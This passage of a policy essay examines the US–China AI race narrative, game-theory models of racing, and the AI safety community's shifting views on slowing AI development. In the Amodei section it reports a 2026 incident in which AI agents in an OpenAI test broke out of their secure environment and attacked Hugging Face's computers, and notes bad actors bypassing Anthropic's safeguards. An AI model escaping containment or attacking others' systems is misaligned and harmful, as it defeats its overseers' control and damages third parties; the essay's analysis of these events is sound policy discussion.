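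Unlike mass quarantine, which was missing from British plans, these options were familiar to everyone in Washington, and legislators had drafted some of them in detail. But an official could reject them by saying that China would win, without estimating how many months a safety test would take or how much those months mattered. Arbel and Tokson complain that governments therefore don't weigh the costs and benefits of AI as they do for drugs, cars and power stations.

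### What China seems to want

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

The best evidence for this is in Chinese policy documents. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and offices to help an economy with an ageing workforce. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and no country won a race for any of those technologies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese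 AI policy, says that the Communist Party has long asked how AI can serve its goals over the next five years.

Spending fits this reading. Graylin puts American investment in AI at between $800 billion and more than $1 trillion a year, at least ten times China's $50–80 billion. The Chinese government has also not gathered the country's computing power in one place, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan describes Chinese leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously but don't believe that everything depends on one breakthrough.

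The critics mostly overlook the possibility that China's modest approach is partly a result of the export controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less money, so it would not make sense for them to bet everything on scale. Chan agrees that the controls are slowing the labs down, at least for now. The approach may therefore be weak evidence of what China would do without the controls. Published plans are also an imperfect guide to a government's intentions. The critics accuse Washington of seeing its own ambitions in China. Team B similarly accused the CIA of attributing American motives to Moscow, but Team B's own account of Soviet aims held up poorly.

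The critics are also a small group who cite one another. Transformer's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and interviewed Sheehan, and Transformer also quotes Chan. Graylin's view appears in an essay and a podcast. Several articles that agree may therefore represent two or three independent judgments. Graylin spent much of his 35-year career helping American companies build businesses in China, so he knows the country and has a reason to prefer open trade with it.

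### Evidence of a real rivalry

Chinese leaders also talk about getting ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping's instruction in October 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a report that China had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. David Edelman, who handled cyber diplomacy in the Obama White House, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Ó hÉigeartaigh. He told Brookings that the race is a political and economic imperative in China, where it is "more baked into the dynamic", while American officials use it more to justify policies after the fact.

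Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls. Edelman says that estimates range from three months to 18. Graylin concludes from the small gap that no lead can last, but an American official could as reasonably conclude that the United States would lose its lead if it paused even briefly.

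In early 2026 the two sides argued over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Graylin answers that labs everywhere distil from one another, and that researchers in China, who publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, have no need to steal ideas. Both claims can be true. If Anthropic's figures are right, the Chinese companies badly wanted to keep up with the leading American models, which is evidence of rivalry. Arbel and Tokson conclude instead that a country that races ahead also helps its competitor follow.

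Military competition does not depend on AGI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre argue that China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry lets it turn commercial AI into weapons and intelligence tools faster. Graylin partly agrees, noting that a model can need over a year of checks before the American military may use it for classified work, and that planners of the 2026 operations in Iran reportedly relied on a model that was 20 months old.

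China's behaviour in the chip market is harder to interpret. The Fortune commentary alleges that Chinese companies and the Chinese military have obtained $10 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips. Yet in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), treasury secretary Scott Bessent says that China has ordered few of the less advanced H200 chips it may legally buy. Beijing seems to want the best chips without depending on an American supplier, as a rival would whether or not it believed the race had a finish line.

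### How long a lead would last

The evidence supports a long competition over chips, weapons and markets. Agreements look foolish because of a stronger claim, that the first country to build AGI will dominate for good. Graylin explains this with game theory. He thinks Washington treats the contest as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. In his view, much of it is closer to a Stag Hunt, in which both do better by cooperating as long as each expects the other to cooperate.

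In a simplified version with invented payoffs, each country either races or holds back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they take greater risks for no advantage. A country that holds back alone gets 0. The two games differ in the payoff for racing alone.

If racing while the other country holds back is worth 6, because the winner dominates permanently, then racing is better whether the other country holds back (6 against 4) or races (2 against 0). Each side would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement is useless unless each can detect and punish cheating. If the lead soon fades and racing alone is worth only 3, the best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is more than two thirds. The United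 States would then benefit from finding out what China intends and giving it reasons to trust American promises, whereas in the first game this information wouldn't change the best choice. Graylin thinks that the commercial contest is like a Stag Hunt, and that the military one is like a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation.

Some history supports the view that leads fade. Graylin and Drexel both point out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. They attribute this to factories and manufacturing skill,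 which are much harder to copy than software.

Their argument is weakest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. They expect diminishing returns, and they expect a competitor to catch up soon after its own systems start improving themselves. But suppose China is three months behind, and each country's speed of progress doubles when its AI reaches a certain level. In the three months before China gets there, the United States makes six months' worth of progress at the old speed. China then speeds up too, but it never catches up, because it stays three months behind on the calendar and six months behind in capability. Further accelerations would widen the gap in capability again. Whether that amounts to dominance depends on what a government could do with such a lead in three months, and whether it would dare to do it against a country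 with nuclear weapons. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published in December, already puts self-improvement at the center of the debate over American controls.

The race could also become real because people believe in it. Each country's precautions can look like preparations for attack, so the other responds in kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race even if it is not doing so now. In China's state-run Global Times, *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings* (Hu and Liu, 2026) presents American controls as a bipartisan effort to hold back China's technology. If China does start racing for AGI, the people who predicted it and the people who said the prediction would cause it will both claim to have been right.

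### Why the idea has lasted

Epistemic closure explains the Biden administration's chip controls fairly well. The officials who designed them came from a few linked institutions, some with the same funder, and the case for the controls came to depend on beliefs about AGI that many specialists did not share. But closure in that community cannot explain why the idea of a race survived the change of government in January 2025. The new officials came from different companies and think tanks, and several rejected the belief in imminent AGI that had justified the old strategy. Critics have also had a platform, publishing through Lawfare, Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations.

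Lobbying better explains why the race is invoked for such different purposes. Anthropic has cited China in calling for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its chips. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Trump's advisers also had close ties to industry. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios a manager at Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. These ties, and the $1 million that several technology companies each gave to Trump's inauguration fund, show that the companies had access, but not that they changed anyone's mind. The intelligence official who recognised a sales pitch in 2017 was not persuaded, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls that Nvidia had opposed for years.

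Companies keep using the argument because it works on politicians. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes senators from opposite parties, Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, talking about beating China or winning against it. Politicians can also use the argument against whoever is in office. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi in September. Electoral politics can explain why the idea has survived under both parties and why nobody has had to say exactly what winning means.

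The simplest explanation for the idea's persistence is that it is largely correct, at least if it means only that the two countries compete over a technology with military uses. But that claim is too vague to settle any of the policies people have based on it. To decide whether to sell a chip or require a safety test, an official also has to assume how long a lead lasts and what it is good for. Officials under Biden and Trump made different assumptions about this, but both described the competition as a race.

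### Several contests instead of one

Some specialists want to keep the idea of competition but divide it up. Kahl and Mitre count five races: to invent the best AI, to bring it into national security, to spread it through the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and to cut corners on safety. Both countries should avoid the last, so Kahl and Mitre want Washington to share information with Beijing on incidents and methods of control. They think America may have a narrow lead in invention but is in a much weaker position elsewhere.

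Drexel describes three ways AI might come to reflect American or Chinese values: one country might dominate, each might build its values into the products it exports, or the two might negotiate controls. He thinks Washington is preoccupied with the first and neglects the others, although nuclear diplomacy helped the United States against the Soviet Union more than its brief monopoly on the bomb did.

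Klaassen and McDonald wrote *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) for a Stimson Center project that is named after the CIA's Red Cell and aims to challenge groupthink in foreign policy. They argue that the country that uses AI most widely will benefit most, and that people have to trust the technology before they will use it. They cite a survey in which 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. On this view, safety testing helps a country compete.

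This last argument makes domestic rules easier to defend to people who care mainly about China. But anyone who relies on it is still judging a safety rule by whether it helps America win, and would have to reject a worthwhile rule that slowed adoption. Dividing the race also doesn't settle what to do about chips. Someone who thinks supplying the world's infrastructure matters most could arrive at much the same export policy as David Sacks.

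### The talks of 2026

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the US and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. They held the first session during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

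Shortly before the visit, the heads of several American AI companies had called for a slowdown or stricter regulation. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States. The two governments then agreed to discuss this shared danger anyway.

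In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He saw no conflict between this agreement and competing with China, and added that American labs had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Months earlier he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

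The talks therefore count against the critics' strongest claim, that the race makes cooperation impossible, but their subjects are limited. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules on AI at the Shenzhen summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Neither government has announced any limit on how powerful a model may become or how fast companies may develop it.

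Even the incident channel is still vague. Two days before that summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

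## The AI safety community and the option of slowing down

Most officials in Washington had little reason to want AI slowed down, because they expected it to bring wealth and power. Many members of the AI safety community thought it might kill everyone. Yet Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022) that they too had historically "dismissed and ignored" the idea of slowing it down. She made fun of people who hoped to design a perfectly good superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) but thought it delusional to hope that people could agree not to build a dangerous one.

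Grace used "slowing down" to mean reducing the general speed of AI progress, moving researchers to safer projects, or halting some kinds of work until there was strong reason to think them safe. Members of the community did discuss versions of this under other names, as they tried not to speed AI up themselves and some planned for companies to coordinate later. Grace found little thought about acting straight away, though she was unsure whether that would be wise and acknowledged that she saw only one corner of a large community. The option still counts as missing because a comparable group had taken it up in the 1970s, when researchers who were learning to combine genes from different organisms organised a moratorium on their own experiments.

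### The reasons people gave in 2022

Grace used a simple game to examine the objection that rivals would carry on. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In this arms race, building is always the better choice. Grace then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. Building alone is now worth −1 on average, because the equal chances of gaining and losing 10 cancel out, leaving only the cost of building. A player should therefore hold back if the other does. But if the other builds, building is worth −6 on average and holding back is worth −10, so building is better.

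The result depends on the chance of disaster, *d*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*d*, which turns negative when *d* passes 45%. If the other player builds, building too makes sense until *d* reaches 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player should do whatever the other does, as in Graylin's Stag Hunt. Grace pointed out that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building. If disaster means a loss of 1,000 units, the lower threshold falls to about 1%, but the upper one stays at 90% because a player who holds back while the other builds faces the same danger.

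In this game, a strong belief in the danger is a good reason not to start a race but a poor reason to drop out of one alone. The objection about rivals therefore had merit, but it depended on what the rivals would do, and people often assumed the worst. Grace also tried a more detailed model in which one side's safety research made the other side's AI safer too. In one example, with a 7% chance of doom from an unsafe system and an opponent who did no safety work, the best choice was still to put everything into safety and lose the race.

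Grace added that if fear of China was the only thing keeping the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both countries slow down. At Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination and Trump opposed global rules, which suggests that fear of China was not the only obstacle.

A second objection was that a pause would be followed by a sudden jump. If better chips and bigger budgets would let the largest training run grow fourfold each year, then after a two-year ban on larger runs, a company could immediately make one 16 times as large as the last. A related argument was that safety research works best on advanced systems, so anyone who can delay AI only briefly should save the delay for later. Grace found these arguments plausible but knew of no decisive analysis of them. Both had reasoning behind them, and the second became important in 2026. They concern when to impose a limit and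 how to lift it, but people used them to dismiss limits altogether.

The third objection was that careful developers would lose most, because they would be the ones who listened. This is a good argument against relying on criticism or voluntary restraint. It is much weaker against a law that binds every company or limits on the supply of chips, both of which Grace listed as ways to slow down.

The claim that politics made a slowdown hopeless had the least support. The researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected regulation to fail because everyone "likes scientific research and technological development". Grace replied with examples of technologies that governments or public distaste had held back for decades, including nuclear power and human cloning. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people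 a year. Grace's own evidence about public opinion was thin and included a make-up artist and a taxi driver who were already worried about AI. But most of the people who said the public couldn't be persuaded hadn't tried.

Some reasons were social. Members of the community had friends at AI companies, and described a campaign for slower progress as "defecting" against them. Grace thought "we might get punished" was more accurate, and agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. This resembles the reluctance to cause disunity that Janis described. It also led people to overlook that somebody outside the community could have lobbied for a slowdown without risking those friendships.

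### The letters of 2023 and 2026

The option reached a much larger public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

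Opinion in the community did change around then. Scott Alexander, the blogger whose objections Grace had been answering, recalls in *Against SURA* (2026) that until about 2023 the conventional wisdom was that a global pause was unlikely, so people prepared to manage without one. Then ChatGPT caught the public's attention, and the community decided that a pause was likelier than it had thought. His account differs a little from Grace's, since he remembers a judgment about the odds where she saw a refusal to think. But on his account too, the community changed its judgment because of the public's reaction, which it had misjudged.

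The change was far from complete. *Big Picture AI Safety* draws on interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, that asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Some said it had ignored policy for too long, while others said it had advocated an unhelpful pause.

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

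The letter's signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. News reports such as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made the letter sound stronger than it was. The signatories accepted the old objection about rivals, writing that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They saw that pressure as a reason for governments to step in, whereas people in 2022 had treated it as a reason to drop the subject.

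One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement helped create "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. When everyone in a group takes the others' silence for agreement, a public list of names can change what people are willing to say, even without a new argument.

### Amodei's two essays

That same month OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of AI agents in a test. The agents had broken out of their secure environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists what followed. On 8 September a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the industry's attitude to safety, and many others publicly echoed the complaint. Two days later Anthropic reported that criminals and other bad actors had repeatedly got past its safeguards.

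That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could have caused a catastrophe. He proposes that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the call.

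Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Grace's list already included this argument that delay is most useful when it comes late. He writes that researchers can learn so much from current models that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

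Amodei has a point about laboratory research, but time has other uses. He adds that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", which was equally true in 2023. The employees complained in July that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace AI. People could have spent the three years since 2023 designing those tools, and could have started before a dangerous model existed.

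In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He does want a law that requires risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limits how fast AI can improve itself, and paces the most advanced work.

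Anthropic also took some steps alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% on the news.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay but wanted much more. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. The group disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. It expects this to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it thinks an agreement with China is probably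 necessary. Even Amodei's extra year or two would use up most or all of that lead, according to the estimates Edelman cited. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts that things will go well if everyone does their job.

### What changed people's minds

Grace had the impression that people moved towards her view when she argued with them in person. But Amodei still rejected a pause in 2023, and her essay had been public for almost four years when he called for a slowdown. New evidence probably mattered more than her arguments to him and to the employees. They all point to AI that speeds up AI research, which they could watch happening at work. *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) cites a November Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely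 release their most capable internal models. Outsiders can't check that judgment, and colleagues who talk every day may be repeating one another. But these employees have the best view of the models, and their judgment goes against their employers' commercial interest.

Pressure probably affected the timing. Amodei published his first essay within days of a resignation at his own company that had attracted wide support.

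Incentives had changed as well. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the leading companies may sincerely want a slower pace and also find it useful, because it would give them time to deal with problems that their own rapid progress has created. One way to judge their motives is to look at what they do before rules require it. A company moved only by self-interest would support rules for everyone and do little until they arrived. Anthropic has let in evaluators and postponed a training run, which counts in its favour, but its own waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants in law. The rise in its share price suggests that investors did not expect these steps to cost much, though this is weak evidence about Amodei's motives, since a company can sincerely take a precaution that costs it little.

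The community as a whole changed its mind about slowing down in 2023, mostly because the public did. Employees and executives followed in 2026, after seeing more capable models and a serious accident. In neither case had anyone in the community gone back to the objections of 2022 and found out which were true.

### The argument over stopping alone

By autumn 2026 the unpopular position was nearly the opposite of the one Grace had defended. In *Against SURA*, Alexander defends it against people who think that a company or employee should "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", whatever the rivals do. He still puts a global pause first, as Plan A. If that fails, he wants the companies most concerned about alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) to stay ahead of the others, then stop just before superintelligence and use their lead to do safety research. He calls this Plan C, and complains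 that older members of the community now scorn it while newer ones don't know that anyone ever took it seriously.

The replies were sharp. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, though he thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he thinks Plan C is much the same as the cruder view that America should simply dominate AI, because in both the good side races ahead to deal with the danger before the bad side gets there. He believes the Bay Area's AI thinkers have shifted from seeking terms that everyone could accept to planning for a small coalition to win.

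Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacked only the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could pause its training runs, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This answers much of the objection that rivals would get ahead, because the company would lose only the time the trial took. It would still have to decide whether rivals were following, and Irving admits that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

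The main difference between these proposals is what happens if the rivals carry on.

| Proposal | Who slows down first | What happens if others carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's Plan A | Everyone, by global agreement | Plan C is the fallback |
| Alexander's Plan C | The most safety-minded companies, at the last stage | They release their system just before rivals catch up |
| SURA, as Alexander describes it | Any company or employee who sees the danger | They stay stopped |
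| Irving's conditional pause | One company | It starts training again |
| Lifland's pause | The United States, while it negotiates with China | It resumes as slowly as it can without losing |
| Amodei's pacing | Companies in democracies, without stopping | Export controls on chips help to protect their lead |

The community had once hardly discussed slowing down, but it was now comparing at least six ways to do it. It may also have become less patient with people who doubt that stopping is right. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, writes that many people find Alexander's position "deeply distasteful and morally wrong", and shares the distaste. But Pace also says that the strongest argument should win, not the loudest, and readers did engage with Alexander's post, which scored 515 and drew 237 comments on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. Irving's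 rebuttal scored 438. Alexander is famous there, so readers might have been less receptive to an unknown writer with the same opinion.

### A small community with one main funder

Newcomers often find the community through student groups, online forums or career advice. They learn its standards from its forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Many are also effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, or belong to the rationalist movement, which grew up around LessWrong and aims to improve people's reasoning.

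Much of the field's work happens in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers and funders work in the same few buildings and often live together or date one another, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. One independent researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to recruit someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. In 2023 the academic David Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

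These habits have advantages. Academic review can take months, which is a long time in AI, and forum discussions are quick and detailed. But people who work in the same office can come to adopt the same research agenda. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) was misguided. He attributes that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

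Most of the AI safety community's funding comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It was also funding criticism of the community through Transformer.

Staff move between the funders, the non-profits and the AI companies. Douglas (2026) notes in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive left to join Anthropic, as did the head of its worldview investigations team. The companies also recruit from universities, and Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI.

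Raymond Douglas uses "inside game" for working with AI companies and "outside game" for putting pressure on them from outside. He thinks a movement needs both, but that the AI safety community has put too much into the inside game because individuals follow their local incentives. Coefficient Giving once made one of its largest grants to secure a seat on OpenAI's board, and has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Constellation, a workplace shared by leading safety groups, has many offices for AI company staff. Douglas understands that it withdrew access from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, because the institute was too confrontational. Young researchers want mentors at the leading companies, and Douglas has heard that some apply for safety fellowships mainly as a quick way into a company job. These researchers are likely to be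 careful about criticising a future employer.

This would help explain how the quasi-taboo Grace describes could arise without anyone forbidding the subject. A researcher who never writes about a pause keeps more careers open, and a funder who never pays for such work keeps better relations with the companies. As with the nuclear planners, recruitment and money can keep people from considering an option long after they have forgotten why it was first ruled out.

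However, several of Douglas's examples are impressions or things he has heard, and he is arguing for a change of strategy. A simpler explanation is that influence over the companies is valuable because they build the dangerous systems. The employees' letter suggests that the inside game can work, since far fewer people could have signed it if everyone worried about AI had refused to join a company. But the letter came only when many employees were already alarmed, and it asked for nothing that their employers had to do.

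The balance may shift further towards the companies. Many of Anthropic's employees are becoming rich and plan to give money to AI safety. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the result to regulatory capture carried out through charities. ("Moloch" is the community's word for a bad outcome that nobody intended.) A non-profit whose donors own Anthropic shares might hesitate to argue that Anthropic should stop training models, even if nobody asked it to keep quiet.

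### Dissent and paid criticism

That post is evidence against closure, since a member published it where the funders and their grantees would read it. An OpenAI employee had earlier used the same forum to publish *Towards More Cooperative AI Safety Strategies*, which called the community's strategies "structurally power-seeking". The employee wrote that members habitually try to raise a lot of money and gain influence in governments and companies, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from self-interest. The employee disclosed working at OpenAI, which has its own reasons to resent the community's influence, but readers can check the examples without trusting the author.

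The 17 interviews also showed more disagreement than the interviewer had expected. Seven experts accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, and four were inclined to disagree. When asked about mistakes, some experts said the community was too insular or lacked independent thought, and some thought it had fuelled a race by supporting the leading companies.

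This is weaker evidence of openness than it seems. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so some of the disagreement came from the selection, as Team B's pessimism did. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. Everyone interviewed took the possibility of an existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, so they were arguing from common ground, as Adler's arms controllers were.

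Funders have even paid for criticism. In 2022 a contest offered $100,000 for critiques of effective altruism. That September the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimates of AI risk, but the fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's business before the contest closed. Coefficient Giving ran a similar contest in 2023 and awarded six essays a total of $225,000. Several winners argued that catastrophe was less likely, or advanced AI further away, than many in the community believed. The judges said they did not endorse all the winning conclusions.

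These prizes brought careful objections into print and showed that critics could be paid instead of shunned, but it is much harder to find a strategy that they changed. The two AI contests were mainly about how likely catastrophe was and when advanced AI would arrive, so entrants had little reason to write about options the community had neglected. If Douglas is right, the largest funder has still not directly paid for any campaign for a pause. A contest also ends when the judges choose the winners, and nobody has to report a year later which grants are different as a result. The same lack of follow-up weakened the red teams at Central Command, whose planners could agree with a challenge without changing their plans.

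### Critics with interests of their own

Some of the community's critics have a financial stake, such as the investors who fought California's safety bill in 2024 and would have borne some of its costs. Other critics say that AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products or get rid of smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Grace, who led that survey, has ties to the community, but most of the respondents were outside it.

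This refutes the claim that the warnings are only marketing. Karpf (2026) makes a better criticism in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He accepts that the insiders believe what they say, but sees no reason for others to believe them, because practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist movement. If its members learned their views from the same few writers, a thousand worried signatories may represent far fewer independent judgments. The overlap is still no reason to think they are wrong, and some of the evidence for their worries, such as the attack on Hugging Face, doesn't depend on what they have read.

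### Resilience as a neglected option

The proposals of 2026 differ on who should slow down and for how long, but all of them focus mainly on how fast the leading companies should move. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI's potential to transform society seriously, but think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the models can do. They therefore focus instead on reforming institutions and building a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one part. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part.

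*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without behaving like a separate species. If this comparison is right, much of the work that would reduce the danger from AI lies outside the AI companies. For example, hospitals need to keep running after a cyberattack, and health agencies need to detect new diseases early.

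Amodei's five principles for legislation all regulate the companies that build AI, which shows how little attention the slowdown debate gives to resilience. The signatories in July did mention security measures and stronger oversight, but as ways to use time that others had secured through a slowdown. Resilience doesn't have to wait for a slowdown. A hospital can improve its backups this year without an agreement with China, and it will be safer whether the next dangerous model comes from Anthropic, a Chinese company or a criminal who has stolen one.

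People in the AI safety community do know about the option. Coefficient Giving has funded work on pandemics for years, and Buterin lists cybersecurity and biosecurity among the problems that society needs more time to deal with. Kapoor and his colleagues had a reason to call their subject neglected, since they were announcing a new research organisation. But nobody in the exchange over Plan C seems to have asked whether a year of preparation outside the companies might reduce the risk more than a few weeks' delay inside one of them.

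Those who expect a hostile superintelligence within three years have a reasoned objection to giving resilience a central place. They will doubt that better backups could stop it and will prefer to spend the time on preventing it. Their view depends on superintelligence arriving soon and getting past the obstacles that slow down other technologies, which Kapoor and his colleagues dispute. A funder unsure who is right has good reason to pay for some work on both resilience and prevention.

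## Forecasting tournaments and debates between opposing camps

Many arguments about AI strategy depend on what people expect to happen, such as when superintelligence will arrive and whether anyone will be able to control it. Opposing camps can disagree about this for years without learning who was right, because words like "soon" and "likely" fit almost any outcome. In a forecasting tournament, participants make numerical forecasts on questions that will have a definite answer by a fixed date, and are scored on their accuracy.

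### The Good Judgment Project

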